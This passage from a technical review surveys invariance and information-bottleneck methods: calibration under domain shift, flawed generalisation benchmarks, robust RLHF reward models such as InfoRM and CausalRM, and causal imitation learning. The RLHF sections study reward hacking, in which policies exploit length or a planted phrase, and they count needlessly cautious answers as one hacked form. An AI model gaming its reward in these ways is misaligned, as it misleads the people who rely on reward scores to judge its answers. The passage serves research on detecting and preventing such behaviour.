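Machlanski and colleagues object that Nastl and Hardt didn't check whether features were stable before calling them causal. Their reply explains the results well, but it doesn't make the causal approach easier to use. Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction, which does check stability, and it returned causes in only one of six tasks. If neither experts nor algorithms can find the stable causes in ordinary tabular data, developers can't rely on them.

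### Calibration across domains

Accuracy can miss part of what IRM is meant to achieve. Sufficiency concerns confidence, because it requires the same output to imply the same label probabilities in every domain. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* therefore compares how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy in different domains.

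The main measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Divide the predictions into $M$ groups by confidence, let group $m$ contain $n_m$ of the $N$ predictions, and compute

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^M\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|.$$

If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 predictions and gets 60 right, the gap between its confidence and accuracy for that group is 0.2. A model that is overconfident by the same amount in every domain can still satisfy sufficiency, so Yoshida and Naganuma look at how much the expected calibration error (ECE) varies between domains. The table shows averages over rotated digits, PACS and VLCS.

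| Method | Accuracy in the test domain | Variance of ECE across domains |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1% | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8% | 9.4 |
| IRM Game | 76.7% | 9.2 |

IB-IRM's calibration is more consistent than ERM's, at almost the same accuracy. On ECE, its average variance is about the same as that of IRM Game, which trains a separate predictor for each domain and averages them. On the study's two other calibration measures, its average variance is the lowest. The advantage over ERM comes from the digits and VLCS data. On PACS, IB-IRM's variance was higher than ERM's, at 22.1 compared with 19.9.

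Equal calibration errors are limited evidence of invariance, because a model could be overconfident in one hospital and underconfident in another and have the same expected calibration error in both. Yoshida and Naganuma also stopped training at a point that made the methods' test accuracies similar. This makes the calibration figures easier to compare, but it uses information from the test domain.

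On Coloured MNIST, a stronger bottleneck penalty improved both accuracy and calibration in the test domain. This result is ambiguous because a model that always answered "50%" would also beat ERM on both measures. ERM scores far below chance in that domain, and a constant 50% answer is perfectly calibrated when labels are balanced. Accuracy would have to be well above 50% to show that the model uses the digit's shape.

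The finding may still be useful in practice. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that keeping entropy low prevents overconfidence, and a doctor who reads a risk of 30% needs that figure to mean the same thing at every hospital.

### Do the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift?

A spurious feature hurts a model only if its relation to the label changes enough. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks lack such a change and therefore can't show whether a method removes spurious features.

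The warning sign is a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models with higher accuracy in familiar domains also tend to have higher accuracy in new ones. Coloured MNIST shows how this can mislead. A model that classifies by colour scores 85% in training, and one that classifies by shape scores 75%. If colours in the test domain agreed with the label in 78% of cases instead of 10%, the colour model would score higher there too, by 78% to 75%, and ERM would look like the more robust method. If they agreed in fewer than 75% of cases, the shape model would score higher, and higher training accuracy would no longer go with higher test accuracy.

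An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the condition in similar terms. A task is a reliable test if the non-causal correlations reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading data sets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that these included many of the image data sets in DomainBed and WILDS. To show what such benchmarks miss, it describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the positive images contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

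Averages can hide the same problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which models that are more accurate on familiar domains do worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set.

Suppose a cue helps on 800 test images and misleads on 200. A model that uses it might score 95% on the first group and 20% on the second, for an average of 80%. A model that ignores it might score 78% on both. The first model has the higher average, even though it does badly on a fifth of the images. A search for groups where a model does badly can also turn up accidental ones, so it matters that the groups the researchers found were semantically coherent.

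#### Results that survive the objection

DomainBed's main result is still useful in practice, since a well-tuned ERM model is hard to beat on shifts like those between its photograph collections. But it doesn't show that penalties fail to remove spurious features, because using those features doesn't lower a model's accuracy on most of the data sets. Nastl and Hardt's results are limited in the same way, except partly for the two tasks where anti-causal features did very badly in new domains. Some relation must have changed a lot in those tasks, and using all the features was still best.

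This objection doesn't apply to the failures on Coloured MNIST and the synthetic WOODS data, because the false cue does reverse there. No method in WOODS solved these problems with training-domain validation. This is strong evidence that a penalty alone isn't enough when the training domains also determine its weight.

IB-ERM's one-point gain on time series is harder to explain, because WOODS and COGS report no test of whether their real data sets contain harmful spurious features. The penalty may have removed such features, or it may only have reduced overfitting, as many forms of regularisation do.

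Evidence about the representations also remains valid, since it doesn't depend on which method scores highest. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) reports that many algorithms make the representation invariant across the training domains but not on unseen ones. In other cases, invariance increases on all domains, but the representations of the unseen domains become less useful. Accuracy alone would not distinguish these two failures, but the first calls for more varied training domains and the second for a weaker penalty.

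A fairer test needs data in which a real-world event changed a misleading correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest natural interventions such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt think that supporters of causal methods should provide such data. Their two candidate tasks are predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals and predicting deaths in hospital after a change of clinical record system.

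## Do information penalties help reward models and imitation policies?

Training a language model on human preferences changes misleading correlations, a kind of shift that many benchmarks lack. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, which moves its answers away from those the reward model was trained on.

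A standard reward model $r$ assumes that people prefer answer $x^w$ to answer $x^l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x^w)-r(x^l))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Length is the best-known spurious feature. People often choose the more detailed answer, and detailed answers tend to be longer. As a made-up example, suppose the learned reward is detail plus half of length. Padding an answer with 4 units of length then adds 2 to its reward, so the model predicts that people would choose the padded version over the original $\sigma(2)\approx 88\%$ of the time, although the padding adds no information. Researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimisation when the reward keeps rising but people's real opinion of the answers falls.

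Preference data usually form a single domain, so there are no differences between domains to penalise, and the information penalty has to be used alone, as in IB-ERM. According to the theory of Ahuja and colleagues, the penalty is most likely to work if length is redundant, which is the case if people choose by detail alone. If some people choose an answer because it is long, length carries extra information about the label, and compression gives no clear reason to drop it.

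### A bottleneck for pairs of answers

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, apply the variational bottleneck to reward models. Their objective is

$$\max\ I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(X;Z\mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the pair of answers, $Y$ records which one people preferred, and $Z$ is the representation. Since the encoder sees only $X$, the second term equals $I(X;Z)-I(Z;Y)$, so this is the ordinary information bottleneck with slightly different weights. One training step works as follows:

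1. A language model encodes each answer as a random code $z$, typically with 128 dimensions.
2. A small network turns each code into a reward.
3. Training lowers $-\log\sigma(r^w-r^l)+\beta(K^w+K^l)$, where $K^w$ and $K^l$ are the KL divergences of the two codes' distributions from a standard Gaussian.

The best setting in their experiments was $\beta=0.1$, which tightly limits how much information the encoder can keep. An encoder that outputs pure noise has a KL penalty of zero and a preference loss of $\ln2$, so the total loss at the optimum is at most $\ln2$. The two KL terms, one for each answer, therefore sum to at most $\ln2/0.1\approx6.9$ nats on average, or 5 bits per answer.

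To observe over-optimisation directly, Miao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, with and without flipping 25% of the labels. With a standard reward model, the gold score eventually fell while the learned reward kept rising, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising.

They then used real human preferences and had GPT-4 judge the final answers. On requests for help, InfoRM's policy (the language model trained against it) won 54.5% of comparisons with the standard policy and lost 12.0%. The usual safeguard is a drift penalty, which keeps the policy's word probabilities close to those it had before reinforcement learning. Against a standard reward model with a tuned drift penalty, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. Its lead over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, was smaller. On AlpacaFarm,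 a collection of general instructions, the two were nearly even, with InfoRM winning 30.3% and losing 29.2%.

### Outliers as a warning sign

Over-optimised answers also tend to lie far from ordinary ones in InfoRM's latent space. The 2024 paper measures this by clustering the new answers and adding up the clusters' distances from the nearest old answers, weighted by cluster size. In the successor, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the Mahalanobis distance:

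$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the codes for answers written before reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary distance, $D$ is measured relative to the codes' normal spread in each direction. Suppose the codes have two independent dimensions with standard deviations 1 and 0.1. A shift of 2 from the mean along the first gives $D=2$, while a shift of 0.5 along the second gives $D=5$.

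If the old codes are Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a significance test. In the two-dimensional example, the 1% threshold is $D\approx3.0$, so the test flags only the second shift. Miao and colleagues found that the share of flagged answers stays low early in training and rises sharply when over-optimisation begins, so developers can use it to decide when to stop.

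They also use the distance as a regulariser during training, called IBL, which replaces the reward $r(x)$ with $r(x)-\gamma D(z)$. This discourages unusual codes but leaves the policy free to change its wording. They derive the same penalty by assuming that the reward is linear in the code and taking the lowest reward over all plausible weights.

The outlier signal misses unusual features that the encoder discards, because they change neither the reward nor the distance. A low share of outliers under IBL is also weak evidence of success, because IBL directly penalises the distance used to identify outliers. GPT-4's labels are a more independent check. GPT-4 marked answers as hacked if they were repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic, and most of these answers were outliers. In a standard reward model's latent space, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking.

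The next table compares both versions of InfoRM with a standard reward model that has a drift penalty. Each cell gives wins and losses as judged by GPT-4, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Over-cautious answers are most common on the harmlessness prompts.

| Language model | InfoRM, helpfulness | InfoRM, harmlessness | InfoRM with IBL, helpfulness | InfoRM with IBL, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
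| Llama2-7B | 64.4–9.9% | 34.9–28.4% | 66.3–9.6% | 42.8–16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5–9.1% | 37.6–32.9% | 76.1–8.8% | 45.2–20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1–14.7% | 29.7–37.8% | 64.8–11.3% | 33.9–27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1–12.1% | 25.1–27.3% | 71.2–6.9% | 42.1–18.8% |

InfoRM alone wins easily on helpfulness, but on harmlessness it loses more often than it wins with two of the four models. The bottleneck therefore doesn't replace a limit on how far the policy can move.

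### Is it the penalty that helps?

Most of these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the information penalty. InfoRM also adds a narrow layer, random noise and a larger reward head, and any of these could reduce overfitting. The cleanest control would be the same network with $\beta=0$, but neither paper reports it.

The closest substitute is a comparison of penalty strengths, $\beta$, in the 2025 experiments with Llama2-7B. The share of outliers rose late in training when $\beta$ was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 and above. Win rates judged by GPT-4 also peaked at 0.1. Since only $\beta$ changed, this is fairly good evidence that the penalty has some benefit.

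The results also allow an indirect comparison of InfoRM and the standard reward model under the same drift penalty, since both were tested against InfoRM with IBL. InfoRM did better than the standard model in these tests for all four language models and on both kinds of prompt. On helpfulness with Mistral-7B, for example, InfoRM with IBL beat InfoRM with the drift penalty by 50.7% to 15.9%, and the standard model with the drift penalty by 76.1% to 8.8%. InfoRM therefore seems to help even when both policies have the same drift penalty, although this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the information penalty and the changes to the network.

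Averaged over the four language models, InfoRM improved accuracy on held-out preferences by 0.3 percentage points on data like its training data and by 2.0 points on four other test sets, as one would expect if it used fewer spurious features. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers, so the reward model probably relied less on length.

### Splitting causal from non-causal factors

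Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the reward model two codes instead of one. Their method, CausalRM, computes a vector $h$ from the prompt and answer and encodes it as a "causal" code $z^c$ and a "non-causal" code $z^n$. Only $z^c$ determines the reward. The encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_cK_c+\lambda_nK_n+\lambda_{\text{rec}}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2-\lambda_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}.$$

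$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, and $K_c$ and $K_n$ are bottleneck penalties on the two codes. The fourth term requires that $h$ can be reconstructed from the two codes together. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary trained to predict people's preference from $z^n$. A gradient reversal layer trains the encoder to increase this loss, as in domain-adversarial training.

The adversary removes information about preferences from $z^n$, but the reward depends on $z^c$. If length predicts preference in the training data, the adversary pushes length out of $z^n$, and reconstruction then favours putting it in $z^c$. Only $K_c$ counteracts this, and its weight is just 0.001. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal code is identifiable under conditions on variability, invariance and sufficiency, but the losses alone cannot separate a cause of preference from a reliable by-product.

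The test results are still encouraging. The table includes GoalRM, which uses a contrastive loss to separate good answers from bad ones. The first column shows how often each reward model identified the better answer on unfamiliar maths tests. The next two columns show the policies' accuracy after training, compared with 66.9% and 80.0% before training.

| Reward model | Better answer, unfamiliar maths | Policy, familiar maths | Policy, unfamiliar maths | Better answer, phrase test |
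|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 70.6% |

In dialogue, with another language model as the judge, CausalRM's policy won 45.5% of comparisons with InfoRM's policy on familiar prompts and lost 16.9%. On unfamiliar prompts, it won 38.7% and lost 19.5%. Two other judges also preferred CausalRM's policy overall.

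#### A planted shortcut

The phrase test in the last column is the most informative because the researchers planted the spurious feature themselves. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, 30% of each kind had the phrase.

If the phrase was added to each answer independently, a model that picks the answer with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right 80% of the time in training. The standard model was right only 70.6% of the time on clean data, so the phrase is the stronger cue. A model that followed the phrase whenever only one answer had it, and otherwise judged as well as on clean data, would score about 62% in the test, close to the standard model's 59.2%.

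InfoRM lost 4.0 points compared with training on clean data, while the standard model lost 11.4. InfoRM did better than the theory would suggest. The phrase carries at most one bit per answer and adds information about the label, so both compression and accuracy should favour keeping it. Noise in the code or the extra layer may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

#### InfoRM's failure in maths

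The policy trained with InfoRM did worse in maths than before reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues found that it often stopped early or didn't give a final answer in the required format. One possible reason is that nearly all the training solutions had a final answer in that format. Its presence would then not help the reward model tell which solution was better, so a tight bottleneck would discard it. This would be another case of compression removing a feature that matters only after the shift.

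However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the code, because the penalty weights also differed: 0.1 for InfoRM and 0.001 for CausalRM. By the earlier calculation, a weight of 0.1 limits InfoRM to 5 bits per answer, while 0.001 would allow 500. Yang and colleagues used the weight recommended in the InfoRM paper, but that recommendation came from dialogue. In their tests, CausalRM's accuracy had already fallen at a weight of 0.01. The ablation labelled "without factorisation" doesn't isolate the effect either, because its scores are exactly the same as InfoRM's.

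#### Removing one loss at a time

The other ablations come closer to isolating the information penalties. All figures show how often the reward model identified the better answer.

| Version | Familiar maths | Unfamiliar maths | Phrase test, familiar | Phrase test, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| No penalty on $z^c$ | 67.3% | 81.1% | 70.1% | 57.1% |
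| No penalty on $z^n$ | 64.0% | 81.6% | 63.9% | 59.0% |
| No penalty on either | 60.4% | 74.6% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| No adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% | 67.3% | 57.2% |
| Standard reward model | 67.9% | 83.0% | 59.2% | 53.9% |

Removing the penalty on $z^c$ lowers performance by about 4 points on unfamiliar data and by less on familiar data, as one would expect if the penalty removes spurious features. But removing both penalties makes the model worse than a standard reward model, which has no information penalty either, so too little compression can't explain the gap. The penalties probably also keep the adversarial training stable, for instance by stopping the codes from growing without limit. If so, part of their benefit is specific to this design.

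### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, and it can learn to rely on by-products of those actions. For example, a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes predicts braking very well in the recordings. But a policy that brakes only when the light is on will never brake, because the light stays off until the car is braking.

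Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, consider a policy that learns only from recordings and can't practise. They assume that each observation is an invertible mixture of a state $s$, which determines the expert's action, and noise $\eta$. The state has the same distribution and dynamics in every domain, while the noise can behave differently in each. There must also be no hidden causes of the expert's actions. Their method, ICIL, learns a shared encoder for $s$ and a separate encoder for $\eta$ in each domain, with five losses:

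- **Invariance:** a domain classifier works against the encoder of $s$, as in domain-adversarial training.
- **Dynamics:** $s$, $\eta$ and the action must together predict the next observation.
- **Mutual information:** training lowers $I(s;\eta)$, so that the two codes do not share content.
- **Imitation:** the policy must predict the expert's action from $s$ alone.
- **Energy:** the policy's action must not lead to a predicted observation that would be unusual for the expert.

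To estimate the mutual information, a further network $T$ maximises

$$\mathbb E_{p(s,\eta)}[T(s,\eta)]-\log\mathbb E_{p(s)p(\eta)}\big[e^{T(s,\eta)}\big].$$

With unlimited data this is a lower bound, like a domain adversary's estimate.

The information term does not compress $s$. If the encoder put everything in $s$ and nothing in $\eta$, their mutual information would be zero, but the policy could still use the dashboard light. The invariance loss and the shared dynamics have to prevent this, so ICIL needs at least two training domains, which must differ in their noise but not in the causes of the action. With only one domain, the classifier has no domains to tell apart, and a by-product with regular dynamics looks just like part of the state.

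#### Results in control and intensive care

In three simulated control tasks, Bica and colleagues added copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training domain and by 2 in the other. In the test domain, the factor was a random number between $-1$ and $1$. In a fourth task, a video game, they rotated the picture 10° left or right in training and not at all in the test. ICIL consistently earned higher returns than the other methods. Adding the IRMv1 penalty to those methods generally didn't help and made training less stable.

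In the first three tasks, the original variables determine the expert's choice, so the copies are redundant features, which IRM may keep. ICIL's domain classifier can detect the copies because their scale reveals the domain.

The fifth task used intensive-care records, and the decision was whether to put a patient on a ventilator. An added variable matched the doctors' decision in 10% of cases in one training domain, 20% in the other and 80% in the test domain. ICIL agreed with the doctors in 85.5% of test cases, compared with 78.3% for plain imitation and 79.4% for the next-best method.

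The size of the gain is hard to interpret. A policy that always did the opposite of the added variable would be right 85% of the time in training but only 20% in the test. Plain imitation scored 78.3%, so it can't have relied on the variable much. ICIL's lead may come partly from its dynamics model or energy term, and comparing whole methods doesn't show what the information term adds.

### Compressing the bias instead of the predictor

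In all the methods so far, the predictor uses what remains after compression. *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (Patil, Maharana and Bansal, 2023) reverses this. It studies models that answer questions about images but can often guess the answer without using the image. For example, a model asked for the colour of some bananas may answer "yellow" even if the picture shows green ones.

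The method takes the features of a trained, biased model and minimises the information in them while keeping enough to predict the answer. The researchers expect the simplest predictive features to survive, and treat them as a representation of the bias. They then remove its influence from the main model. Suppose, for illustration, that they do this by subtraction. If the compressed features give "yellow" a score of 3 and "green" 0, while the full model gives them 3.5 and 2, the differences are 0.5 and 2, so the answer changes from "yellow" to "green". The paper reports better accuracy on several data sets with shifted distributions, without a loss on familiar data.

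Compressing the predictor assumes that the invariant feature takes less information to encode than the spurious one, while compressing a bias model assumes the opposite. In Deng and Jia's label-copy example, compressing the predictor keeps the spurious feature, so compressing a bias model would isolate that feature, as debiasing requires. In the illustration of Ahuja and colleagues' Theorem 4, the spurious feature is a noisier copy of the invariant one, so compressing the predictor works, but a compressed bias model would capture the invariant feature and debiasing would remove it.
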